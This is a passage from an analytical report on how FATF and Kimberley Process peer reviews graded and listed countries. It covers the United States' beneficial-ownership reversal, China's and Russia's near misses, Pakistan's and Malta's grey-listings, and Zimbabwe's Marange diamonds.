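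FATF assessors visited the United States between 18 January and 5 February 2016. FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in the United States* (2016) rated the country non-compliant on Recommendation 24, which covers the ownership of companies, and partially compliant on Recommendation 25, which covers trusts. It also gave the country a low rating on outcome 5, which measures whether the authorities can in practice find out who owns or controls a company or trust.

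Apart from the one low grade for effectiveness, FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) lists four high grades, four substantial and two moderate. The high grades were for confiscating criminal assets, prosecuting terrorist financing, and enforcing sanctions against terrorists and weapons proliferators. American courts handed down more than 1,200 money-laundering convictions a year, and the government confiscated over $4.4 billion in 2014.

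The other large weakness was the regulation of gatekeepers, the professionals who set up companies and handle property deals. Lawyers, accountants, estate agents and most company-formation agents had few duties to check their clients or report suspicious ones. These gaps led to three more non-compliant grades, on Recommendations 22, 23 and 28. The two weaknesses compound each other, because a lawyer with no duty to find out who owns a company can register it in a state that doesn't require that information.

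The U.S. Justice Department's *Financial Action Task Force report recognizes US anti money laundering* stressed the good grades, calling four high ones "unprecedented", though it also mentioned the low one.

### Reform and reversal

After entering enhanced follow-up, the United States requested no upgrades in its first two follow-up reports, according to FATF's *United States* (2020). In the third, FATF raised the country's rating on Recommendation 10, which covers banks' customer checks, from partially to largely compliant. The United States remained non-compliant on company ownership.

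Congress addressed that in the Corporate Transparency Act, part of a defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021 over President Trump's veto. The act required companies to disclose their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Reporting began on 1 January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

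In March 2024, less than three months after reporting began, the FATF raised the United States' rating on Recommendation 24 by two grades, from non-compliant to largely compliant (FATF, *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). In follow-up reports, the FATF grades only laws and rules, so the upgrade did not depend on whether companies were filing or whether the police were using the data. The low grade for outcome 5 did not change.

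In October 2024, the U.S. Treasury Department's *FATF Completes Fourth Round of Mutual Evaluations* (2024) still presented reform as preparation for the next review, saying the department was continuing to pursue reforms "in advance of" the evaluation, with a visit expected in early 2026.

But under the next administration, FinCEN issued an interim rule in March 2025 exempting domestic companies, and on 11 August 2026 it announced a final rule that made the exemption permanent. According to Morrison Foerster, only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they have to name only their non-American owners. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Treasury repeals ownership reporting rules for US companies*, pointed out that they also don't have to name Americans who helped them register. Banks lost a database that they had hoped would help with their own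 customer checks, according to Sanneh (2026), in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*.

FinCEN also plans to delete the reports it received from domestic companies before the interim rule, about 15 million in all, and has asked the National Archives for authority to do so. It cited "privacy, information security, and the trust of the public", and many people who commented on the interim rule had asked for deletion, as Pycraft reports. Deletion would make a later reversal harder, because a future government would have to collect the reports again.

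The FATF did not lower the grade when the United States cut back the law. Recommendation 24 is not one of the six core recommendations, so the procedures did not provide for a new grade between evaluations, and the next evaluation was due only in 2026. The United States therefore kept a "largely compliant" grade for more than a year and a half after the interim rule, although its reporting system no longer covered its own companies. The episode shows how a state can get a higher grade for a new law and keep that grade after gutting the law, though a small country could have benefited from the same gap in the procedures.

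In September 2025, after the reversal, the FATF's president called shell companies the "getaway car" for criminals and promised to make them a key part of the new round of evaluations. BNN Bloomberg's *Financial crime watchdog calls for countries to come clean on shell companies* (2025) noted that the United States and Switzerland had both weakened their transparency rules that year.

### The 2026 evaluation

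The assessors visited from 9 to 27 March 2026. The Plenary adopted their report in October, and the FATF published it on 1 December. According to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026), the report's main finding was that gaps in corporate transparency and in the regulation of professionals outside finance leave an otherwise mature and highly capable system vulnerable.

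According to Pycraft, the United States got high or substantial grades on nine of the 11 outcomes, and compliant or largely compliant grades on 30 of the 40 Recommendations. It got low grades on the other two outcomes, ownership transparency and supervision outside the financial sector, and was rated partially compliant on Recommendations 24 and 25.

| Date | State of the law | Recommendation 24 | Outcome 5 |
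|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | No federal reporting of company owners | Non-compliant | Low |
| March 2024 | Domestic and foreign companies must report | Largely compliant | Not graded again |
| 2026 | Only some foreign companies must report | Partially compliant | Low |

The assessors bluntly criticized the exemption, finding that the United States had not shown the narrower reporting to be proportionate to the risks and that nobody checks the information companies submit. They estimated that 11,667 foreign companies a year would report, compared with the 32 million companies the original rule was meant to cover. The first figure is annual and the second is a total, so they are not strictly comparable, but the ratio is about 1 to 2,700. The assessors also asked the government to remove the exemption for American owners.

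The assessors acknowledged that investigators could identify owners in complex cases, but wrote that scattered information and slow access prevented them from looking systematically for companies involved in fraud, drug trafficking and sanctions evasion. *Limited Corporate Transparency Opens the Door for Fraud & Other Crimes*, published in October 2026 by the US government's auditor, the GAO, similarly warns that drug cartels and fraudsters may disguise who owns a company to launder money or obtain federal funds.

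The United States' 2026 grade on Recommendation 24 looks generous. The country was rated non-compliant in 2016, when it had no federal ownership reporting, and partially compliant in 2026, when its reporting system left out all domestic companies. On the FATF's scale, these grades mean major and moderate shortcomings, respectively. The assessors may have had good reasons for the higher grade, since Recommendation 24 covers many requirements besides a register and the FATF had revised the standard between the two evaluations. The change made no difference to referral, because both grades count equally toward the thresholds.

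The Treasury announced the result on 6 November, almost a month before anyone outside could read the report, so its own account was the main one available until then. According to Pycraft, the headline of its release presented the result as FATF recognition of the effectiveness of the American system. That was a fair description of nine outcomes.

Under enhanced follow-up, the United States now has three years to complete a list of priority actions. Its policy on ownership is moving away from what the assessors asked for. They visited before the August rule, so they graded a temporary exemption that has since become permanent, though the rule and the planned deletion appear in a footnote to the report.

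### How far the United States was from referral

The FATF's four tests for referral are easy to apply to the published grades. The table also includes China, whose evaluation the next part discusses.

| Test | Limit in the fourth round | Limit in the fifth round | United States 2016 | United States 2026 | China 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing grades on the 40 Recommendations | 20 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
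| Failing grades on the core six | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| Low or moderate outcomes, at least two of them low | 9 | 9 | 3, one of them low | 2, both low | 8, four of them low |
| Low outcomes | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In 2016 the United States was far below three of the four limits and one short of the fourth. It failed two of the six core Recommendations, 10 (banks' customer checks) and 20 (suspicious transaction reports). It was rated largely compliant on three others of the six, Recommendations 3, 6 and 11. If the assessors had rated it one grade lower on any of those three, it would have met the test for referral.

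This makes the result sensitive to small amounts of leniency or error. Suppose that each of the three largely compliant grades had a 10 percent chance of being one step too generous, independently of the others. The chance that at least one was too generous, and that the United States therefore belonged in the referral process, would be:

1 − (0.9)³ ≈ 27%

The 10 percent figure is hypothetical, and the assessors may have graded Recommendation 10 or 20 too harshly, in which case the correct grades would put the country further from the limit. But any government that compared its draft grades with the limits would know which ones to contest.

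The ownership gap did not contribute to that near miss, because Recommendations 24 and 25 were outside the core six. Under the rejected proposal to add them, the United States would have had four failing grades in the core group, one more than the three required for referral. The upgrade of Recommendation 10 in 2020 would have cut the number to three. It would have fallen below the threshold only in March 2024, when the upgrade of Recommendation 24 would have left Recommendations 20 and 25.

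By 2026 the United States again had ten failing grades. The limit for referral had fallen from 20 to 15, so the country was five short of it instead of ten. The FATF put the country in enhanced follow-up without referring it, which implies that it failed at most two of the six core recommendations, if the FATF applied its own rule. The 2024 totals suggest that Recommendation 20 was the only core failure left before the new evaluation. If it was still failing in 2026, the rejected proposal to add the two ownership rules to the core six would have led to referral again. The other rejected proposal, to refer countries for a single low outcome, would also have led to referral.

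On effectiveness, the United States moved further from the limit on low or moderate grades but closer to the limit on low grades, partly because the FATF had rearranged the outcomes. In 2016, outcomes 3 and 4 each covered both banks and gatekeepers, and good results for banks helped keep both grades at moderate. The FATF now grades the two sectors separately. The financial sector does well, and the weakness outside it appears as a single low grade. This shows the problem more clearly, but it reduced the number of low or moderate outcomes from three to two.

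The rules on company ownership, trusts and gatekeepers account for only five Recommendations and two outcomes, so even failing all of them would leave the United States well short of the written threshold for grey-listing. Before the evaluation's result was known, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked whether the country would ever be grey-listed.

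### China was closer on more tests

China's grades in 2019 were much worse. An IMF-led team carried out the evaluation, and the Plenary adopted it that February. China was compliant on seven Recommendations, largely compliant on 15, partially compliant on 12 and non-compliant on six. It got no high grades for effectiveness and only three substantial ones. Its four low grades were for private firms' preventive measures, ownership transparency, sanctions against terrorists, and sanctions against weapons proliferators.

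China would have been referred if it had failed two more Recommendations, or if one more outcome had been rated moderate instead of substantial. Failing three of the six core Recommendations would also have led to referral. China failed at least one of these, Recommendation 6 on terrorist sanctions. It also failed both ownership Recommendations, so if those had been in the core group, it would have had at least three failing grades there and been referred.

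China's near miss suggests bargaining more strongly than the American one does, because China was close to several limits at once. Bargaining might produce grades like these, poor enough to be credible and just good enough to avoid the process, but one country's results prove very little. If states had bargained their way under the limits, many more evaluations should fall just below them than just above, especially among powerful states.

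Some circumstances also make a friendly deal less likely. The IMF led the team, which kept other governments at some distance from the drafting. An American official, Marshall Billingslea, was FATF president when the Plenary adopted the report, during a trade war between the United States and China. But a Chinese official, Xiangmin Liu, took over the presidency in July 2019, so China had influence inside the FATF too. Neither fact shows what happened to any particular grade, and a president cannot change a report without the members' consensus.

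Under the fifth round's tighter limit of 15 failing grades, the FATF would have had to refer China, which had 18. As an FATF member, China would also have had priority for active review under the 2024 criteria. China in 2019 was a rare example of a great power with many gaps in its laws.

Follow-up reports over the next three years roughly halved the number of failing grades, so China's current record no longer puts it over the new limit. China has also introduced beneficial ownership reporting, which the United States has dismantled. Chinese companies began reporting their owners to the authorities in November 2024, with an exemption for some small firms, and a revised anti-money-laundering law took effect in January 2025. The next evaluation, which should reach the Plenary in 2027, will assess both whether the new laws exist and whether they work. If China again received 15 or more failing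 grades, the FATF would have to start the listing process for one of the world's two largest economies or openly depart from its own rule.

### Malta's listing

Malta, an EU member with about half a million people, is a useful comparison because its laws got similar marks to those of the United States. MONEYVAL, the FATF's regional counterpart for much of Europe, evaluated Malta in 2019 and gave it nine failing grades, all partially compliant. The United States had ten failing grades in 2016, four of them non-compliant. By the time the FATF grey-listed Malta in June 2021, follow-up reviews had raised all nine of its failing grades to passing ones.

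The FATF listed Malta because of its low effectiveness ratings. Nine of its 11 outcomes were rated low or moderate, two of them low, which is the minimum for referral. The United States had three outcomes rated low or moderate in 2016. The two records were therefore different, and a supporter of the FATF's system could reasonably answer that Malta was listed for performing badly in practice in almost every area, while the United States did so in only a few.

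The FATF's different treatment of Malta and the United States is harder to defend on company ownership alone. Malta already had a register of beneficial owners. During its year on a public list, the FATF's action plan required it to show that the register was accurate and that companies faced real penalties for false entries. Malta's grade for ownership transparency cannot have been worse than that of the United States, which already had the lowest grade available. Yet the United States has spent a decade in enhanced follow-up without being publicly listed, and has ended up exempting the kind of companies that Malta had to check.

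A hidden owner can also move far more money through American companies than through Maltese ones, so the FATF could press the United States harder than Malta and still be equally strict with both. Instead, the United States' good marks for work such as terrorism prosecutions offset its persistent failure to record who owns companies.

Another peer review system uses the same kind of averaging. In 2018 the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which reviews how well countries share tax information with one another, rated the United States largely compliant overall, the second-best of four grades, although the gap in its ownership records remained. The overall rating also covers areas such as access to bank records and the handling of foreign requests, so a country with capable investigators can offset poor ownership records.

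### Candid grades or earned ones

On one reading, the assessors graded both countries candidly and the thresholds then spared them. The evidence for candour is good. Assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for ownership twice, ten years apart, and plainly rejected its justification for the exemption. They rated China low on four outcomes. FATF's *Horizontal Review of Gatekeepers' Technical Compliance Related to Corruption* (2024) also published a separate country sheet on each member's rules for lawyers, estate agents and similar professions, including those of the United States and China. A body trying to protect its strongest members from embarrassment would be unlikely to publish all of this.

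On the other reading, the United States stayed out of the listing process because its enforcement is strong. It prosecutes money launderers, seizes their assets and helps foreign police, which are the results the standards are supposed to produce. This explains the American record on effectiveness better than favouritism does. The United States would have reached the limit of nine low or moderate outcomes in 2016 only if six more grades had been lower, and it is hard to believe that influence alone raised that many.

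A weakness in this second argument is that convictions and confiscations measure only the cases that investigators find. If company records hide the owners, some cases never start, and nobody can count them. A country with large police forces can therefore report high totals and still miss a large share of the money that passes through its anonymous companies. The assessors found that the US authorities lacked a systematic way to identify such companies, which suggests that the United States has this problem.

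Strong enforcement explains much less of China's position. Only three of China's outcomes were rated substantial and it had 18 failing grades, but it stayed out of the process because its totals were slightly below the old limits. The simplest explanation is that the limits were set there and the assessors reported what they found, though only the confidential drafts could show that no grade was negotiated.

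The two readings can both be true of the United States. It probably earned most of its high marks, and it also benefited from rules that give little weight to its worst flaw. Backtracking is one of the grounds for nomination, and the United States clearly backtracked in March 2025. As far as is publicly known, no government nominated it, and neither reading explains why.

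## Russia's suspension compared with Pakistan's listing

FATF members can nominate a country for the listing process whatever its grades. The United States successfully used nomination against Pakistan in 2018. Ukraine has wanted the FATF to list Russia since 2022, but members have not agreed. In both cases, the accusers relied more on what the country had done than on its grades, and the country had supporters in the Plenary.

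### How Pakistan lost its supporters

Pakistan had already been on the grey list from 2012 to 2015. It left after bringing its anti-terrorism law into line with FATF and United Nations requirements, according to Law360's *Adding Pakistan to 'Gray List' Has Important Consequences* (2018). During 2017 other members complained that it was failing to freeze the assets of groups controlled by Hafiz Saeed. Saeed founded the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, and the United States and India hold him responsible for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. In November 2017 China blocked an attempt to put Pakistan back under review, ThePrint reported. The FATF's Asia-Pacific regional body suggested waiting for Pakistan's next full evaluation, due in 2019, but India objected.

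The United States tried again in January 2018, with support from Britain, France and Germany. According to The Hindu, the four countries accepted in their letter that Pakistan had a system against money laundering and terrorist financing but said it did not work well enough. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported the specific complaint that Pakistan let Saeed hold rallies and raise funds, and let two organisations linked to him operate, despite UN sanctions.

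Members first discussed the motion on Tuesday 20 February. China, Turkey and the Gulf Cooperation Council, a Saudi-led group of Gulf monarchies, opposed it. Stopping a proposal took three objections, so all three had to keep objecting unless another member joined them. An early report in The Express Tribune suggested that Russia had objected too.

Pakistan's foreign minister announced on Twitter that night that there was "no consensus for nominating Pakistan". The United States then brought the proposal back, citing the tweet as evidence that Pakistan did not take the FATF's confidentiality rules seriously. By Thursday night China and Saudi Arabia had stopped objecting. The Hindu and ThePrint reported that no objections remained, while Dawn's source said that Turkey still objected, though one objection would not have been enough to block the proposal.

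In three accounts of China's change of mind about Pakistan, its position in the FATF influenced the decision, though the details differ slightly. According to Foreign Policy's *Financial Crimes and Punishment* (2018), China wanted the FATF's vice-presidency and needed India's support, which India would give only if China stopped protecting Pakistan. ThePrint also reported a deal between the two delegations over a larger role for China. The Hindu's sources said that China had just become vice-chair and may have wanted to look responsible.

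Less is known about the Gulf states. The United States lobbied Saudi Arabia and Germany lobbied the others, but the reports do not include what either offered. According to Dawn, Pakistan had announced a troop deployment to Saudi Arabia partly to win the Gulf vote. The Express Tribune later reported that when the Gulf representative raised a hand to speak, an American delegate rushed over and asked for silence, but the only sources for this were Pakistani officials, whose side had lost.

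Pakistan had also tried to address the complaint. Firstpost's *China, Saudi Arabia withdraw support for Pakistan at FATF* (2018) reports that, shortly before the meeting, Pakistan amended its anti-terrorism law to cover everyone on the UN's list and began seizing the assets of one of Saeed's organisations. Some delegations replied that Pakistan had acted only because of the pressure, so this was the wrong time to relax it. Western diplomats told The Hindu that another rally by Saeed that week had hurt Pakistan's case. The complaint was therefore serious, but the evidence can't have changed much between Tuesday and Thursday, so the bargaining probably decided the result.

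The FATF grey-listed Pakistan in June 2018 and removed it in October 2022.

### What Russia lost and what it kept

Russia joined the FATF in 2003 and held its presidency in 2013–14. After Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, members barred it that June from holding leadership or advisory posts, taking part in decisions on standards, peer reviews or membership, and supplying assessors, according to Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency. Members added more restrictions in October and suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023.

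In its suspension statement, the FATF (2023) said that Russia's actions ran counter to its core principles of promoting the security, safety and integrity of the financial system, and grossly violated the commitment to cooperation and mutual respect under which members had agreed to apply the standards. It mentioned reports of arms trade with countries under UN sanctions and of malicious cyber activity, but did not identify any Recommendation that Russia had failed.

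Russia still has to apply the FATF's standards and pay its dues. It also remains a full member of the Eurasian Group, the FATF's regional body for Russia and several of its neighbours. That group took over the follow-up to Russia's last evaluation. The FATF promised to consider at every Plenary whether to lift or change the restrictions.

Suspension limits what Russia can do inside the FATF, whereas blacklisting would change how banks elsewhere treat Russian money. In February 2025, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then the FATF's president, called the suspension unprecedented and "different than any process of greylisting or blacklisting" (AML Intelligence, 2025).

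The FATF grey-listed South Africa and Nigeria on the same day it suspended Russia, according to DW's *Anti-money laundering group FATF suspends Russia* (2023). Those two countries, both at peace, received a public warning about their financial systems, while Russia, which had invaded its neighbour, did not. One reason is that the lists are meant to deal with weak controls and financial threats, not to punish aggression. It is harder to settle whether Russia also posed the kind of financial threat that justifies listing.

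### Ukraine's requests

Ukraine is not a member of the FATF, so it has to persuade members to act for it. According to Vinokurov's *Russia not added to FATF's "blacklist" again* (2024), Ukraine has repeatedly asked for Russia to be blacklisted since April 2022.

Before the October 2023 meeting, Ukraine's Ministry of Finance set out its case in *Ministry of Finance urges the FATF to blacklist russia*. It cited President Putin's admission that the Russian state had financed the Wagner mercenary group with about $1 billion, and Russia's growing arms trade with Iran and North Korea, both on the black list. It also argued that Russia had failed to stop its cryptocurrency exchanges from handling money linked to terrorists and criminals.

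The ministry also alleged that Russia was blackmailing FATF members. It said Russia had appealed to China and Saudi Arabia to protect their trade with it, and had threatened to change important commercial and defence arrangements with India unless India helped block further action. It also said Russia had pressed African countries to approve its observer status in their regional body. The ministry offered no evidence for these claims, and Ukraine had an obvious interest in making them. But the claims are specific, and the delegations concerned would know whether they are true.

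The ministry had asked for a statement on the risks from Russia as well as a listing, and the FATF issued the statement four months later, in February 2024. FATF (2024) noted Russia's growing financial ties with countries under FATF countermeasures, the risk that money would reach weapons programmes, and ransomware attacks. It called these risks grave and told all countries to remain vigilant. But a statement like this leaves each government to decide what its banks should do.

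Ukraine tried again at the October 2024 meeting with a dossier that also covered the laundering of proceeds from stolen grain and minerals, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Anti-money laundering watchdog refuses to blacklist Russia* (2024). Artemchuk's *Global financial watchdog FATF once again refuses to include Russia* (2024) adds that the dossier covered the use of Telegram channels and cryptocurrency to fund terrorism. Three people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among the countries that rejected the request, and two of them also named Brazil. Comsure's *Russia FATF's 'blacklisting' rejected by China, India and others* (2024) reports that one source said the proposal had been postponed to gather more evidence. The FATF declined to comment.

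If three objections are enough to block a decision, Russia had one or two more than it needed. Its opponents would have had to win over at least two of the four countries, or three of the five if Brazil objected. Pakistan had three known objectors, so the United States needed to win over only one. South Africa was itself on the grey list in October 2024, but listed members keep their say in decisions.

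The FATF has said less about Russia since then. Its February 2026 communiqué, FATF (2026), confirmed the suspension in one sentence and referred readers to the statement of February 2024. After the June 2026 meeting, Іванов (2026), in *Чому Росія випала з поля зору FATF*, complained that the FATF had stopped issuing the separate statements on Russia that it regularly made from 2022 to 2024. Іванов partly blamed poor lobbying by Ukraine's financial monitoring service. That may be fair, but FATF members had already condemned Russia for three years and could have continued without Ukraine's help.

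The FATF left Russia's suspension in place at its October 2026 meeting. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, shows that it added no country to the black list. Olga Polyakova, a deputy governor of Russia's central bank, told a parliamentary committee in November that Russia had faced 14 nominations, all at Ukraine's request and none with formal grounds, according to ПРАЙМ's *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026). The FATF holds three Plenaries a year and held 14 from June 2022 to October 2026, so her figure would fit one nomination at each.

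### Russia's grades were far from the limits

Russia's last full evaluation was in 2019. FATF's *Russian Federation* lists seven compliant grades, 28 largely compliant, five partially compliant and none non-compliant. On effectiveness, Russia got two high grades, four substantial and five moderate. FATF's follow-up report, *Russian Federation's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024), raised three of the five partially compliant grades and lowered the previously compliant grade for new technologies, which include crypto-assets.

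| Test for referral | Limit in the fourth round | Limit in the fifth round | Russia 2019 | Russia after follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing grades on the 40 Recommendations | 20 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Failing grades on the core six | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Low or moderate outcomes, at least two of them low | 9 | 9 | 5, none of them low | Not graded again |
| Low outcomes | 6 | 6 | 0 | Not graded again |

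Russia's 2019 grades alone would not have led to referral under any of the tests. It had half as many failing grades as the United States had in 2016. The proposals that members rejected in the strategic review would not have led to referral either, because Russia had no low outcome, and adding the two ownership rules to the core six would have given it two failing grades in that group, one short of the threshold.

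This record has limitations. The 2019 evaluation came before the full-scale war, and nobody has published a FATF grade for how well Russia's controls have worked since the invasion. The experts who raised the three grades came from China, India and Uzbekistan, according to the Eurasian Group's *On publication of the follow-up report of the Russian Federation* (2024). Two of those countries reportedly opposed Russia's black-listing the following year. But the FATF itself checked the report for quality and consistency, and the same experts also lowered a grade. Even without their upgrades, Russia would have had six failing grades, far fewer than 15.

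### The argument that power protected Russia

The argument for favouritism has three premises:

1. Russia posed a substantial threat to the financial system, which is a ground for nomination.
2. Members had listed Pakistan, a weaker state, on a comparable case.
3. The members that blocked Russia's listing did so because of its power, not because the case was weak.

If all three are true, Russia received a favour that Pakistan did not.

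The first premise has good support, since the FATF itself described the risks from Russia as grave. The second is only partly right. Both countries had laws that looked adequate and were criticized for what they did in practice. But Ukraine wanted Russia on the black list, while Pakistan's accusers wanted only the milder grey list. Some of Russia's supporters might have given way over a grey-listing, as Pakistan's did. A request to grey-list Russia for one clearly defined failure would have been a fairer comparison.

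The third premise is the hardest to establish. Vinokurov notes that China, India and South Africa had also refrained from imposing sanctions on Russia. Their objections may therefore simply have followed their general policy on the war. Tom Keatinge of RUSI told the Kyiv Independent that it was unclear why the FATF had not gone further, though he called the organisation "fractured" over geopolitics.

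Assuming that Russia's suspension needed consensus like the FATF's other major decisions, too few of Russia's supporters objected to stop it. The suspension did not require Chinese or Indian banks to treat Russian payments any differently, but a black-listing would have. Those governments may have accepted the suspension but opposed a black-listing to protect their trade. They may also have believed that a club can exclude a member for starting a war but should keep its lists for countries with weak financial controls. The votes alone are not enough to distinguish these motives.

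Still, the two cases suggest how power helps a country keep its friends' support. Pakistan had friends, but other countries could offer them something they wanted more. Russia's supporters had their own reasons to keep trading with it, and a large economy gives more countries such reasons. Russia was suspended anyway, so its power protected it only partially, if at all.

### The case for refusing to list Russia

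Defenders of the outcome can reply that the FATF should list countries for failing its standards, and that Ukraine's case rested mostly on the war and on sanctions evasion, so refusing to list Russia was consistent. Russian officials made a stronger claim. TASS's *FATF avoids putting Russia on its penalty lists* reported that the FATF had found "no objective reasons" for a black-listing. The FATF's communiqué contained no such finding, and the lack of consensus on listing Russia does not mean that the FATF cleared it.

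The reply is stronger than its source. The suspension statement is mainly about the war. FATF standards require countries to enforce UN sanctions, but not those of the United States or the European Union, so helping a Russian company evade European sanctions does not necessarily break any Recommendation. Russia's laws are also much better than Iran's. According to FIN-FSA's summary, a central reason Iran is still on the black list is that it does not adequately criminalise terrorist financing and has no proper system for freezing assets. Russia was rated largely compliant on criminalising terrorist financing in 2019, and follow-up raised its rating on asset freezing to the same level.

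The reply fails on North Korea, which is under UN sanctions. Recommendation 7 requires countries to apply the financial ones, and Keatinge said Russia was breaching both the sanctions and the FATF's standards by working with North Korea. Russia's passing grade on Recommendation 7 covers only its legal rules as they stood in July 2023, and its effectiveness in practice was only moderate even in 2019. The FATF also considers conduct when it explains the black list. According to FIN-FSA, the FATF cites weapons financing in its statement on North Korea and scams run from Myanmar in its latest statement on that country.

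So the reply answers much of Ukraine's dossier, but not all of it. A narrow nomination over North Korean weapons financing would have answered the objection that Ukraine was using a technical body to punish Russia for the war, though it might still have failed.

### Would the same defence have helped Pakistan?

Pakistan tried something very similar. Dawn reported that the country's foreign ministry called the nomination procedure "unprecedented" and a violation of FATF practice, and argued that Pakistan had dealt with most of the American concerns before it left the grey list in 2015. Pakistan also believed the motive was political, but FATF listed it despite these objections.

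If members should wait for proper grades before they list a country, they had more reason to wait for Pakistan than for Russia. Pakistan's next evaluation was only about a year away, and the regional body was willing to wait. Russia's is due in 2028, nine years after its last.

Pakistan's claim was weaker on substance. The complaint against it was about money for terrorists under UN sanctions, which one of the six core Recommendations covers, and Saeed was appearing openly at rallies. Pakistan could not argue that the case was about something else. Russia could argue this about the invasion but not about North Korea, because that complaint also involved UN sanctions and a FATF standard. On North Korea, members were probably less strict with Russia than they had been with Pakistan.

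### The European Union acts alone

In July 2025 the European Commission, itself a FATF member, gave itself until the end of the year to finish reviewing any country that was suspended from the FATF but not on the FATF's lists, which meant only Russia. It eventually put Russia on the EU's own list of high-risk countries.

The Commission adopted the measure on 3 December 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1675* (2025) gives three grounds:

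- Russia's financial intelligence unit, the agency that analyses reports of suspicious payments, answers directly to the president, and Russia has restricted cooperation with "unfriendly countries".
- Reforms have made the ownership of companies and trusts harder to trace, so that Russia no longer meets the FATF's Recommendations.
- Russia's rules on crypto-assets fall short of FATF standards.

The final text (European Commission, 2026) appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 9 January 2026 and took effect 20 days later. It created a new category for suspended FATF members, with Russia as the only entry. Banks in the EU must now apply enhanced due diligence to business involving Russia.

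Unlike the suspension, the Commission's decision rests on alleged failures to meet financial standards, so it partly answers the claim that nobody had a case against Russia on those grounds. But the Commission called its analysis "prima facie" and based it on immediately available information. Its finding on ownership also conflicts with the Eurasian Group's report, which left Russia largely compliant on both ownership Recommendations. Russia may have changed its rules after July 2023, when the report's coverage ends, or one of the two assessments may be wrong. The assessments agree on crypto-assets, where even the experts from China, India and Uzbekistan gave Russia a failing grade.

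The Commission also described Russia's cooperation with North Korea as an acute risk. This is the strongest part of the case for a FATF listing, but the Commission could not use it as a legal ground for its own listing, because EU law will not treat the financing of weapons programmes as such a ground until July 2027.

The EU acted alone and so did not need consensus in the FATF, but its rule binds only banks and other firms in its own member states. Keatinge had argued that a FATF black-listing would matter most in countries indifferent to Russia's conduct, because it would force their banks and regulators to pay attention to the transactions they handled. The European list places no such duty on banks in China, India or Saudi Arabia.

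## Zimbabwe and other disputed cases in the Kimberley Process

Kimberley Process decisions require absolute consensus, JCK reported, so a single objection can block one, whereas it reportedly takes three to stop a listing in the FATF. A poor state with one loyal neighbour should therefore be safer in the diamond scheme than in the FATF. In the best-known test, Zimbabwe escaped suspension in 2009 even though reviewers had called for it.

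The scheme has 60 participants, representing 86 countries because the EU counts as one, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). If one objection blocks a participant's suspension, and each of the other 59 participants independently has a 1 percent chance of objecting, the suspension passes 0.99⁵⁹ ≈ 55 percent of the time. If each has a 5 percent chance of objecting, it passes only about 5 percent of the time. With 38 members and three objections needed to block a suspension, as in the FATF example, the same probabilities give 99 and 70 percent.

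As in the FATF, the consensus rule can also keep a restriction in place once members have adopted it.

The definition of conflict diamonds matters as much as the consensus rule. According to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*, the definition covers rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to pay for armed conflict against legitimate governments. It does not cover violence by a government's own forces. Every participant must also meet minimum requirements for its controls, such as issuing a certificate for each export shipment and keeping smuggled stones out of the legal trade. A country can fail these requirements even if no rebels are involved.

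### What reviewers found at Marange

Marange is a diamond field in eastern Zimbabwe, near the border with Mozambique. Security forces killed more than 200 miners there in late 2008, according to the campaign group Global Witness. The Kimberley Process sent a review mission from 30 June to 4 July 2009. The Mail & Guardian reported that Liberia's deputy mines minister led it.

*Final KP Review Mission Report Calls Zimbabwe to Suspend Self from KP* (Golan, 2009) describes the mission's harsh report. Team members saw soldiers using civilians to dig illegally and three army personnel overseeing the washing of gravel. They heard first-hand accounts of killings and rapes. Trade statistics showed a gap of 470,084 carats for 2008, or 59 percent of the country's production, up from 30 percent the year before. The team concluded that government bodies were directly involved in taking diamonds out of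 Marange and that the smuggling should count as Zimbabwe's own act.

The mission's first recommendation was that Zimbabwe admit its non-compliance and suspend itself from the trade. The mission also asked the scheme's Participation Committee to consider every available measure, including suspension for at least six months. The campaign group Human Rights Watch, in *Kimberley Process* (2009), adds that the mission wanted the army to leave the fields immediately.

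The assessment itself shows little sign of favour, although other participants carried it out and an African official led it. Not every review in the scheme was as good. *Diamonds and Human Security 2009* (2009) describes a nine-member team that visited Guinea in 2008, spent less than two hours outside the capital and had not finished its report almost 11 months later.

### A work plan instead of suspension

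The members met in Swakopmund, Namibia, from 2 to 5 November 2009. They accepted the mission's main finding and agreed that there were "credible indications of significant non-compliance". But they adopted a Joint Work Plan instead of suspending Zimbabwe. The Kimberley Process's *Administrative Decision* reproduces the plan in full.

The plan required a monitor acceptable to both sides to inspect and certify every shipment from Marange before export. Zimbabwe also had to commission an independent audit of its stocks by 1 March 2010, tighten controls on the Mozambican border, and accept a follow-up mission. The plan set no date for the army's withdrawal. Soldiers would leave as investors moved in and set up their own security, so the government could keep them there by being slow to find investors.

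According to Human Rights Watch, Israel and Canada pushed to suspend Zimbabwe. South Africa, Namibia, Tanzania, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Russia opposed suspension and called for technical assistance instead. Like Zimbabwe, the four African states belonged to the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc. Because suspension required absolute consensus, any one of them could have blocked it.

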